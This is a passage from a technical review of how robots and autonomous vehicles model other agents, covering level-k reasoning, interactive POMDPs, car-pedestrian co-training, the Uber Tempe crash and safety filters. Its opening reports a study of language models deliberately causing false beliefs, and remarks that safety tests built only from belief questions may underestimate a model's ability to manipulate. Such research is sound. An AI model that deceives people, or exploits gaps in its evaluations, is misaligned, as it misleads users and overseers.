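| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6% | 0% |

All six models were better at causing true beliefs than false ones. This gap probably reflects a lack of skill, not a reluctance to deceive, because causing a false belief is harder and requires the model to control what each character doesn't see. Slater and colleagues call the gap a positive signal for alignment, which seems optimistic. The two Haiku models almost never caused a false belief, but GPT-5, the best model tested, was only 8 percentage points worse with false beliefs than with true ones. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably better at this.

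The study provides less evidence about deception in practice. The characters go wherever the model sends them, and the goals have no motive behind them, so the results don't show when a model would choose to deceive someone. The human participants were also non-experts, recruited online, who had passed two practice tasks and used a drag-and-drop display instead of text.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about what the characters believe. GPT-5 got at least one question wrong for 102 of the 440 false-belief tasks, but it completed 74 of those 102 tasks when it had to act. A safety test that consists only of questions about other people's beliefs could therefore underestimate how well a model can manipulate those beliefs.

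## Training among agents that learn and adapt in return

A pedestrian may step out in front of an oncoming car because they expect it to brake, while the car may keep its speed because its model predicts that the pedestrian will wait. Most of the methods so far treat the pedestrian as reacting to the street, but here each side's best action depends on what the other predicts it will do.

### Beliefs about beliefs

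*Level-k reasoning* deals with this by stopping at a fixed depth. A level-0 agent ignores the other's reasoning. A level-1 agent assumes the other is at level 0 and chooses the best response to that. A level-2 agent assumes the other is at level 1, and so on.

Suppose the pedestrian has walked far enough past the van to see the car and be seen by it. Crossing is worth 4 points to the pedestrian if the car brakes and −16 if it doesn't, and waiting is worth 0, so the pedestrian should cross only if the probability that the car brakes is above 0.8. The car's penalty is 1 for braking and 100 for a collision, so it should brake if the probability that the pedestrian steps out is above 0.01. The level-0 car always keeps its speed, and the level-0 pedestrian steps out half the time, without looking.

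| Level | What the car does | What the pedestrian does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps its speed | Steps out half the time |
| 1 | Brakes, in case a level-0 pedestrian steps out | Waits, because a level-0 car won't brake |
| 2 | Keeps its speed, because a level-1 pedestrian waits | Steps out, because a level-1 car brakes |

If both reason at level 1, the car brakes, the pedestrian waits, and they lose a little time. If both reason at level 2, each expects the other to give way and they collide. Deeper reasoning is no safer in itself, because an agent's prediction is reliable only if the other agent reasons exactly one level below it.

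The *interactive POMDP* of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, doesn't commit the car to a single guess about the other's level. It adds a model of the pedestrian to the hidden state. The model m can be a simple rule, such as "every action is equally likely", or a full planner with its own rewards and beliefs, including beliefs about the car. After its own action a and observation o, the car updates its belief about the physical state and the model together:

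b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(a_ped | m) × T(s′ | s, a, a_ped) × Z(o | s′, a, a_ped) × P(m′ | m, s′, a, a_ped)

The sum runs over the earlier states, the earlier models and the pedestrian's possible actions a_ped. The first four factors account for what the pedestrian probably did, how the street changed and how well the predicted result matches what the car observed. To compute the last factor, which is new, the car considers everything the pedestrian might have observed and how each observation would have changed the pedestrian's belief.

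A level-2 car can assign probabilities to a pedestrian being level 0 or level 1. If it gives level 0 a probability above 0.02, its estimate of the chance that the pedestrian steps out exceeds 0.01 and it brakes. It can't represent a level-2 pedestrian, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that an agent of limited depth may fail to predict a more sophisticated one.

The computation required grows quickly with depth. To predict the pedestrian, the car has to solve the pedestrian's planning problem, which contains models of the car, each with its own planning problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that with M models at each level, depth l requires solving roughly Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3.

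*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces computation by sampling. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's behaviour as if that agent could see the whole state, so prediction time grows only linearly with the depth of nested reasoning. This simplification suits agents with good sensors but not a pedestrian behind a van, who is in danger because they can't see the whole state.

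### Learning together

*Co-training* replaces this explicit reasoning with practice. The car and the pedestrian both learn in a simulator, and each adapts to what the other currently does. In the simplest version, each agent treats the other as part of the environment, so both face the non-stationarity described in the opening section.

*Centralised training with decentralised execution* makes learning steadier. During training, a critic network estimates expected future reward from the full state, including facts that no agent could observe. Separate actor networks choose each agent's actions from that agent's own observations. After training, the designer discards the critic and keeps the actors.

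*Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert, 2021) used the simpler version for one car and one pedestrian at an unmarked crossing. The car could brake or accelerate, and the pedestrian could wait or walk. Each lost 0.01 points per tenth of a second and 10 points in a collision, so a collision counted as much as 100 seconds of delay. To imitate human misjudgement, the researchers added random errors to the pedestrian's observations, with a standard deviation of up to 50% of the true value. They also trained a car with a scripted pedestrian who set off whenever the car was at least 3 seconds away.

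Both cars avoided every collision when the errors were 10% or less. With the scripted pedestrian, the collision rate rose to 0.135% at the largest errors. With the learning pedestrian, it peaked at 0.125% when the errors were 30%, then fell as the errors grew. The learning pedestrian had learned to cross recklessly and leave the car to brake, which Trumpp and colleagues compare to a game of "crosswalk chicken". A car can predict a pedestrian who nearly always crosses more easily than one who hesitates.

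The low collision rate therefore depends on the car seeing the pedestrian in time, and nothing in this simulator blocks its view. A pedestrian with the same habit would be in serious danger if a parked van hid them from the car. Trumpp and colleagues expect the co-trained car to do better on real roads because it learned from a wider range of behaviour, but they didn't test either car with unfamiliar pedestrians.

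### Twelve pedestrians with a hidden trait

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) co-trained a car with 12 pedestrians, using a central critic. The simulated map has two junctions and six crosswalks. The pedestrians follow fixed routes and learn only when to go or wait. Each has a jaywalking tendency τ, drawn at random between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode and hidden from the car. When a pedestrian decides to go, the probability of crossing away from a crosswalk is 0.25 × τ, so even pedestrians with the highest τ use a crosswalk three times out of four.

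Over 500 test episodes, the co-trained car reached its goal 78% of the time and collided 14% of the time. The figures were 65% and 20% for a car trained on its own among scripted pedestrians who never waited, and 35% and 33% for the best rule-based car. Aryan and colleagues also tested each trained car with both kinds of pedestrian.

| Car | Pedestrians | Goals reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
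| Trained alone | Always go | 65% | 20% |
| Trained alone | Learned to wait | 65% | 16% |
| Co-trained | Always go | 76% | 16% |
| Co-trained | Learned to wait | 78% | 14% |

Replacing pedestrians who always go with ones who learned to wait lowers the collision rate by 4 points for the car trained alone and by 2 for the co-trained car. Replacing the car trained alone with the co-trained car lowers it by 4 points among pedestrians who always go and by 2 among those who learned to wait. Each side's learning accounts for about half of the 6-point improvement, while the car's learning accounts for nearly all of the extra goals.

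People on a real street have not trained with the car, so the rows with pedestrians who always go are more relevant. In those rows, co-training reduced collisions by 20%, compared with the 30% that Aryan and colleagues report when both the car and the pedestrians have learned. With 500 episodes per row, a difference of 2 percentage points could be due to chance.

The paper describes the pedestrians' waiting as emergent, but they received a bonus of 0.3 for waiting near a fast-approaching car. Walking at 1.5 m/s earns them 0.3 points of progress per time step, so if the bonus applies at every step, waiting is rewarded as much as walking. Trumpp and colleagues' pedestrian had no such bonus and learned to do the opposite. The behaviour a simulated pedestrian learns is much better evidence about its reward than about real people.

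Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but was involved in 62% of collisions. If the remaining collisions all involved people on crosswalks, a jaywalking crossing was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision. The car averaged 8.08 m/s within 3 metres of a jaywalker, close to its top speed of 8.33 m/s, and 5.43 m/s within 3 metres of a crosswalk user. Aryan and colleagues conclude that the car failed to anticipate jaywalkers. This is plausible, but a car that had only learned to slow down at crosswalks would show the same difference in speed.

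In another test, removing jaywalking altogether lowered the collision rate only from 16% to 15%. If jaywalking caused 62% of collisions, the rate should have fallen to about 6%. This may be partly because an episode ends at the first collision, so a car that avoids a jaywalker has more time to hit someone else. The rate did rise to 28% when half of all crossings were jaywalking.

The car can't infer a pedestrian's tendency from their earlier behaviour, such as jaywalking ten seconds ago, because its actor is a plain two-layer network without recurrent connections and the paper lists no past observations among its inputs. The critic does receive the tendencies, but it is used only during training. The networks described earlier for inferring drivers' traits, by contrast, have access to movement histories.

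Memory would not have helped much in this simulator, however. Seeing a pedestrian jaywalk once raises the average estimate of their τ from 0.5 to 0.67, but it raises the probability that their next crossing is a jaywalk only from 0.125 to 0.17. A fair test of trait inference would need pedestrians whose past behaviour better predicts what they will do next.

### Pedestrians with human limits

Co-trained agents adapt to each other's superhuman abilities as well as their habits. A simulated pedestrian with perfect eyesight who can reach full speed instantly has little incentive to behave like a person. Earlier game-theoretic models have a similar problem. For example, *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of full rationality but still gives the vehicle and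 the pedestrian perfect senses.

In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) gave the pedestrian and driver agents human limits. Each agent judges the other's distance from its angle below the horizon, which it perceives with a small random error. An error of 0.01 radians shifts the pedestrian's estimate by about 0.6 metres when the car is 10 metres away and by 2.2 metres when it is 20 metres away. The pedestrian also sees less sharply away from its direction of gaze, so it has to choose where to look. A Kalman filter turns these noisy observations into a belief about the other agent's position and speed.

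The limits on movement are simpler. The pedestrian can change speed only between steps and loses reward for the effort, while the car responds gradually to its driver. Each agent knows its own limits and how these limits vary across the population, as players in Harsanyi's games know their own type and the probabilities of the other players' types.

The researchers compared the trained agents with 34 real encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds, starting each simulation from the real positions and speeds. They also trained a network to copy the recorded behaviour.

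| Model | Average position error | Final position error |
|---|---|---|
| Copies recorded behaviour | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |
| Co-trained, no human limits | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Co-trained, visual limits only | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Co-trained, movement limits only | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Co-trained, both | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |

Without limits on movement, pedestrians rushed across and never let the car go first. With limits on both movement and vision, they learned to look towards the oncoming car, although the reward had no term for looking. With visual limits alone they didn't, probably because someone who can dash across without penalty has little need to watch the traffic.

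Even the best model only roughly reproduces real encounters. In encounters where the real car went first, the model usually had the pedestrian go first, and a car trained with such pedestrians could form the wrong expectations about who gives way. Wang and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same 34 encounters, but the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers held out a third of the data at a time.

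These simulated pedestrians estimate where the car is, but they have no explicit belief about whether it will stop. Tzigieras (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, a doctoral thesis from Leeds, studied how people form that belief. Participants in a pedestrian simulator watched cars approach and rated whether they were stopping. Tzigieras compared three explanations of the ratings:

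- A model based only on visible deceleration struggled when the car kept a constant speed.
- A model that assumed the driver would do whatever was most beneficial handled most situations, but was less accurate when the car had nearly stopped.
- A model combining the two matched the average ratings almost perfectly, and did so again in a second experiment with new speeds and manoeuvres.

This is good evidence that pedestrians reason about drivers as well as watch them. Tzigieras suggests that expectations matter most while the car is far away, and that observed braking matters more as it gets closer. A car that plans to stop but brakes late may therefore leave a pedestrian believing for several seconds that it won't. However, the ratings measure what people believed, and someone who thinks a car is probably stopping may still wait to be sure.

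### Models that nobody asked for

A trained agent may learn to model other agents even if its designer didn't build in a mechanism for it. Researchers test for this by checking whether a *probe*, a simple decoder, can recover a fact about another agent from the activity inside the trained agent's network.

In Matiisen, Labash and colleagues' *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. A probe of one agent's first hidden layer predicted which landmark another would end up covering with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The same probe did worse on the agent's raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to extract, though this doesn't prove that the agent used it.

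Agents trained by the standard method also failed with unfamiliar partners. In one run, an agent had learned a role that suited its training partners, covering the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes. The researchers then paired it with two agents that each always went to a fixed landmark. The group succeeded in 78% of episodes when these partners left the third landmark free, and in 5% or less when they left either of the others free.

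Shuffling the agents' order in each episode prevented fixed roles, and the agents then succeeded about as often with the stubborn partners as with trained ones. Matiisen and colleagues also used shuffled agents for the probing test, because a probe of the original agents could score well by always predicting each agent's favourite landmark. So the agents whose intentions could be decoded were trained differently from those that failed worst.

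*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with agents that have memory. In a cooperative cooking game, an agent worked with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup, and it could tell its partner which job to do. The agent was rewarded only for soup, but probes could read the partner's speeds from its memory, with accuracy that improved during the episode. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through, soup production recovered after the agent reassigned the jobs.

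The result depended on the agent having influence. When it couldn't assign jobs, its memory held much less information about its partners, even less than that of an agent trained with a single partner. In the street example, this suggests training a car with memory among varied pedestrians whose behaviour it can affect. But the cooking partners followed fixed policies and never modelled the agent in return. The probes also tested for the partners' abilities, which are easier to observe than a false belief about the road.

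An agent that has information about others may still not act well on it. In Juneja, Lu and colleagues' *EnactToM* (2026), seven frontier language models correctly answered an average of 45% of direct questions about others' beliefs. On hard household tasks that required using such beliefs, no model completed any task reliably over three attempts. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found that even accurate inferences about teammates can make a team do worse when several observers share the same mistakes.

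### Cars that always yield

If a car brakes for every pedestrian, people learn that they never need to wait. In the crossing game above, a pedestrian who is certain that the car will brake gains 4 points by stepping out every time. On a busy street the car might hardly move, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

One game-theoretic solution is to make the car slightly unpredictable. If it brakes with probability exactly 0.8, the pedestrian gains nothing on average by stepping out. At equilibrium, the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.01, and the two collide in 0.2 × 0.01 of encounters, or one in 500. That rate would be intolerable, but it depends on the losses assigned to a collision. If a collision were a thousand times worse for both, the car would need to keep its speed in only about one encounter in 4,000, and collisions would fall to about one in 400 million encounters.

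Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a version of this idea called Sequential Chicken on a real vehicle. The game divides the approach into small steps. At each step, the pedestrian and the vehicle both choose to go slow or fast, and the model calculates each choice's value from the games that could follow. In the solution, each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer. The model measures all values in seconds, so it scores a collision as the delay that someone would accept to avoid it.

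In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of the vehicle, which drove at no more than 0.2 m/s. The participants had to take small steps so that they moved slower by a similar factor. They went first in 57% of the conflicts, and they yielded more as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts. The best fit implied that they would accept a delay of only 3 seconds to avoid a collision, compared with the 100 seconds assumed in the vehicle's controller.

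The 3-second figure does not measure how much people value their safety, because the vehicle was too slow to hurt anyone, a safety operator sat on board, and the model counts an uncomfortably close pass as a collision. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. This is small but direct evidence that people act more aggressively when they know something will stop the vehicle. Soni and Fox did not include a car that always yields, so the experiment can't show how much an occasional refusal to yield would reduce such behaviour.

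They also suggest that the threat need not be a collision, since coming uncomfortably close may be enough to deter people. But a threat only works on someone who has seen the car. If a pedestrian steps out from behind the van without noticing the car, and the car keeps its speed to deter them, it will hit them. Before refusing to yield, the car would need strong evidence that the pedestrian knows it is there.

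## When the model of the other agent is wrong

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph. According to the NTSB's crash report, the software tracked her until the impact but did not predict her path correctly or slow down for her.

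### What the software in Tempe assumed

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a typical goal for objects of its class. It normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it could assign a bicycle the same goal. Objects of unknown class had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

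The system never classified this woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it had no record of her moving across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
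| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would still have been early enough for the car to stop. Based on the speeds and distances in the report, the car was then about 46 metres away. It would have needed about 38 metres to stop, assuming a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s².

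Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside crosswalks. The designers had evidence of this behaviour, but the software had no goal it could assign to people crossing there. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

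After a full investigation, the NTSB could not determine whether the woman failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake, though it found that drugs had possibly impaired her perception and judgement. The software could have predicted her path from her movement across the road, without a model of what she believed about the car.

### Becoming certain of the wrong answer

The type update described earlier has a similar weakness, because it can divide probability only among the policies on its list. Suppose the list contains the same two types, cautious (which moves towards the road with probability 0.2 in each time step) and reckless (0.8), but the real pedestrian moves with probability 0.4. The table shows the result of the update if the pedestrian moves in exactly 40% of the steps.

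| Time steps observed | Moves | Robot's belief in "cautious" | Predicted chance of a move | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.996 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.999999 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The robot's prediction was closer to the truth before it had observed anything. The pedestrian's twelve pauses in the first 20 steps outweigh the eight moves, so the robot's belief converges on the type that fits better, even though that type fits badly. The robot then predicts half as many moves as the pedestrian will make.

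More data may not correct a wrong model of another agent. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), a paper on agents with wrong models, points out that Bayesian beliefs need not converge to the truth if the prior excludes it. Experiments can miss this problem if they include the true model among the candidates. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) tested type-based agents in 78 simple two-player games, and the opponent's true type was always one of ten candidates. The agents often identified it within 3 to 5 rounds, but this doesn't show how they would behave if it were missing.

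The same paper shows that a belief can be wrong even when every individual type is on the list. In one example, two players never have the same type, but the agent keeps a separate belief about each. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations of types, although two of them never occur.

Giving a robot a wider list of candidate models of human behaviour helps. In the freeway simulations, planners did much worse when drivers varied more than the planners' models allowed for. But designers can't list everything people might do, so a robot also needs a way to detect when none of its models fits.

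### Testing a hypothesised policy

The type update compares candidates only with one another. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) instead tests whether a single hypothesised policy could have produced the observed actions.

Their method scores the actions. One of their scoring rules takes the probability of each action under the hypothesis, divides it by the probability of the most likely action, and averages the results over time. Under the "cautious" hypothesis, a pause scores 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1 and a move scores 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A truly cautious pedestrian would average 0.85, while the pedestrian in the table averages 0.70. To judge whether chance could explain that gap, the algorithm generates many sequences of actions from the hypothesis and learns how much their scores vary. It rejects the hypothesis if the gap is too unusual, with a threshold of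 0.01 in the main experiments.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried this on simulated agents that chose actions at random, with probabilities that changed over time. Most combinations of scoring rules kept correct hypotheses and rejected wrong ones nearly 100% of the time. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds. A rule that only compared how often each action occurred did badly on its own, because over a long run all the random agents used every action about equally often.

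The test was less reliable with agents that adapted to the other player. It usually kept correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, because it relies only on observation. If two policies differ only in how they respond to something that never happens, observation can't distinguish them. For example, a self-driving car can't learn whether a pedestrian would freeze at the sound of a horn until somebody sounds one. Accuracy improved when the observing agent acted at random, which provoked more varied responses, but a car can't safely do that near people.

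The test may also need more observations than a street encounter provides. As a rough estimate, a cautious pedestrian has a 0.03 probability of moving at least 8 times in 20 steps, which is too high to reject the hypothesis at the 0.01 level. The probability of moving at least 20 times in 50 steps is about 0.001, which is low enough, but the pedestrian would probably have crossed by then. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's simulations ran for 10,000 steps.

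A robot that rejects its hypothesis about another agent still has to act. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that it form another hypothesis or fall back on a default plan, such as the one with the best worst-case result.

### Inferring how far to trust the model

A robot can also lose confidence in its model gradually, starting with the first surprising step. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this with the exponential rule that Baker and colleagues used for roughly rational agents:

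P(u | x; β, θ) = exp(β × Q(x, u; θ)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(x, u′; θ))

Here u is the person's action, x is their position, θ is their assumed goal, and Q is the value of the action for reaching that goal. The sum runs over all possible actions u′. Researchers usually interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as *model confidence*, a measure of how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing. For example, someone who walks round a coffee spill looks irrational to the robot only because its model omits the spill.

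The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after every action:

new b(β) ∝ P(u | x; β, θ) × old b(β)

Between updates it moves the belief slightly back towards uniform, so that older observations count for less.

This example uses only two values of β and leaves out that adjustment. A pedestrian is walking along the pavement, and the robot assumes they are heading for a distant bus stop straight ahead. The pedestrian can step one metre forwards, backwards, towards the road or away from it. Q is minus the distance each step adds to the journey, which is 0 for a step forwards, −1 for a step to either side and −2 for a step back. The probability of a step towards the road is 0.045 with β = 3 and 0.25 with β = 0.2. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to β = 3.

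| What the robot has seen | Belief in β = 3 | Predicted chance that the next step is towards the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| One step towards the road | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Two steps towards the road | 0.23 | 0.20 |

With β fixed at 3, the prediction would have stayed at 0.045. Three steps straight ahead would raise the belief in β = 3 back to 0.89, so the robot doesn't stay cautious for long after a brief detour.

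Lower confidence spreads the prediction in every direction, including backwards. This can't represent a pedestrian who is deliberately crossing, because even at β = 0 each of the four steps has a probability of only 0.25. Fisac and colleagues therefore also describe a joint belief over β and the pedestrian's goal. The robot can then learn that the pedestrian is heading across the road if that is among the possible goals. Otherwise, β falls and the robot at least relies less on the goals it has. In Tempe, this method would have needed the record of earlier positions that the software stopped using.

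Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone flying to a goal in the same room. They compared this drone with drones that used a fixed low or high confidence.

- When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three methods did about equally well.
- When people walked round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone usually kept further away from them and also arrived sooner.
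- When people walked to two known goals and then an unknown one, the distances were similar, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

The coffee spill result is surprising because one might expect a drone with permanently low confidence to keep the furthest away. A likely reason is that the model underestimates how far a person walking steadily will get, because at β = 0.05 it predicts an almost random walk, which on average goes nowhere.

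The drone's safety limit was also approximate. The drone accepted plans with a collision probability of up to 1%, but calculated this from the single most dangerous moment, not the whole flight. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to compensate. The recorded people couldn't react to the drone. A later version of the work, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), connects the method to reachability analysis, which ignores probabilities and considers every action a person could take.

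### Guarding against every possible action

*Reachability analysis* calculates the situations from which the ego agent can stay safe whatever the others do, within set limits on their movement. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* gives the standard equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u_ego of min over u_other of V(x′) }

The safety margin g(x) is negative if the state x is a failure, such as a collision. The ego agent chooses its best action u_ego, the other agent replies with the most harmful action u_other, and x′ is the resulting state. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the ego agent acts as well as possible against the worst opponent. If V(x) is zero or more, the ego agent can stay safe.

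A safety filter can use V to check each planned action. It allows the action if V is high enough in the resulting state, and otherwise substitutes the safest available action, such as hard braking. The filter requires a limit on how fast the pedestrian can move, but not their type or beliefs.

The top speed assumed for a pedestrian changes the distances at which a car is unsafe. Suppose a 4.5-metre-long car is travelling at 10 m/s and a pedestrian stands 2 metres from its path. Given the stopping distance calculated earlier, the car can stop in time if it is more than 12 metres away. A pedestrian who can move at up to 2 m/s needs at least a second to reach the car's path, so a car less than 5.5 metres away will be completely past by then. If the car can only brake or hold its speed, it is unsafe between 5.5 and 12 metres. If the pedestrian could be on a Segway moving at 8 m/s, they could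 reach the path in a quarter of a second, and the car would be unsafe anywhere within 12 metres.

The Tempe car had a rule that worked against this kind of protection. When its software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. After the delay, the software slowed the car only gradually, because its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Constant braking at 7 m/s² from detection would have reduced this to roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

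### Filters that use beliefs about intent

A filter that must always allow for a Segway will often slow the car down needlessly. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* describes a *belief-space safety filter*, which uses the car's belief about the person to narrow the range of actions it guards against. The filter ignores any type whose probability falls below a threshold, 0.2 in the experiment, and guards against the worst action the remaining types allow. In the example above, lowering the probability of "Segway" from 0.25 to 0.15 would shrink the unsafe range from the full 12 metres to the stretch between 5.5 and 12 metres.

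The paper compares this filter with one that ignores beliefs in 1,000 simulated encounters with a person trained to cause failures. An encounter counted as safe if the car avoided the person and stayed on the road.

| Filter | Safe runs | Tasks completed within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores beliefs | 77.7% | 37.6% |
| Uses beliefs | 94.3% | 99.8% |

The more cautious filter was less safe, which is odd because an exact worst-case filter would never fail from a safe starting position. Neural networks approximated both filters, because the exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about seven dimensions and this problem has 18. Approximation errors probably caused some of the failures, and some runs may have started in situations where the cautious filter had no safe action. The experiment shows that beliefs help approximate filters like these, but not that they make an exact filter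 safer.

Using beliefs also brings back the risk of a wrong model. The filter's guarantee holds only if the person's actual movement lies within the range the filter still guards against. The true type doesn't have to be on the list, as long as some remaining type allows the same movement. This requirement is weaker than the type update's, but it may still not be met. The person moved outside the predicted range in 475 of a further 20,000 simulated runs. Of those 475 runs, 338 (71%) ended in a failure, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%).

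As a remedy, the paper trains a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference will hold. If so, the car uses the belief-based filter. Otherwise it switches to a more conservative filter or hands control to a human driver. Among the starts that the classifier accepted, failures fell from 438 to 107 per 20,000 runs. Some of this improvement comes from excluding the difficult cases, about 5% of the total, and the paper doesn't measure how safely a fallback would handle them. The statistical guarantee also covers only the simulated opponent used in the test.

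*Safety with Agency* (2025) avoids this dependence on inferred intent with a filter that does not explicitly model human intentions. The filter assists a person driving a racing car, changing their actions as little as possible. But sharing control with a driver is a different problem from predicting what a pedestrian will do.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Worst-case caution becomes impractical when many people are nearby. Someone who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 3 metres after two seconds. If people are scattered at random, with an average of one per 10 square metres, about 94% of the ground is within somebody's reach in that time, and a robot that refuses to enter any of it can hardly move.

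This is the same freezing robot problem that cars face if they always yield, but with a different cause. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe how a planner in complex surroundings judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They argue that the problem has little to do with individual predictions or their uncertainty. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) counts growing uncertainty as one cause, but agrees that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not prevent freezing if the planner has no model of cooperation.

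For example, suppose three people are walking side by side towards a robot on a pavement 3 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide, and they are evenly spaced, which leaves four gaps of about 38 centimetres. A robot 60 centimetres wide can't fit through any of them, so if its planner assumes the people will keep walking straight, it won't find a way past, however precise its predictions are. In reality they would probably move closer together and let the robot pass. A planner can find this solution only if it predicts how people will respond to the robot.

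In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a planner that models cooperation in 488 runs among real people. It performed about as well as remote human operators at densities of nearly one person per square metre. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. This is strong evidence that cooperation matters in crowds, where people can see the robot and usually have room to adjust.

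*Frozone* (2020) presents a method to reduce freezing without relying on pedestrians to cooperate. The robot predicts which pedestrians are likely to block it and steers away from the area where it would get stuck. The method is for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the paper states that avoiding freezing altogether in denser crowds is hard unless people cooperate.

### Worst-case reasoning only near a collision

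A model of cooperation can also be wrong, as it was for the agents that failed with unfamiliar partners. In *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Fernandez and colleagues watched people encounter a robot in a public atrium. Some people cooperated with it, some kept well away, and others cut close in front of it.

Their planner assumes that everyone will cooperate unless a person could cause a collision by changing speed within a set limit. It then assumes the worst and discards any plan that could end in a collision. Hypothesis injection, described earlier, also accounts for unusual movements, but it adds them to a fixed share of the samples whether or not a collision is near.

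Lo and colleagues simulated cooperative, cautious and aggressive pedestrians, while the planner still assumed that everyone was cooperative. In tests with one robot and one pedestrian, the robot had no collisions, but it was slower when the model was wrong. Its average delay rose from 0.66 seconds with cooperative pedestrians to 1.09 with cautious ones and 1.60 with aggressive ones.

They then compared three planners in 20 trials with three pedestrians of randomly chosen types.

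| Planner | Trials where the robot planned from the start to slow down | Trials where it did slow down | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst throughout | 100% | 100% | 4.95 s |
| Assumes cooperation, with a last-moment safety check | 30% | 100% | 3.35 s |
| Assumes the worst only where a collision is possible | 85% | 100% | 3.22 s |

The mixed planner reduced the delay by 35% compared with assuming the worst throughout. It was hardly faster than the planner with a last-moment check, and with so few trials that difference could easily be due to chance. Its clearer advantage was planning most of its slowdowns in advance, which makes the robot's movements smoother and probably easier for people to anticipate.

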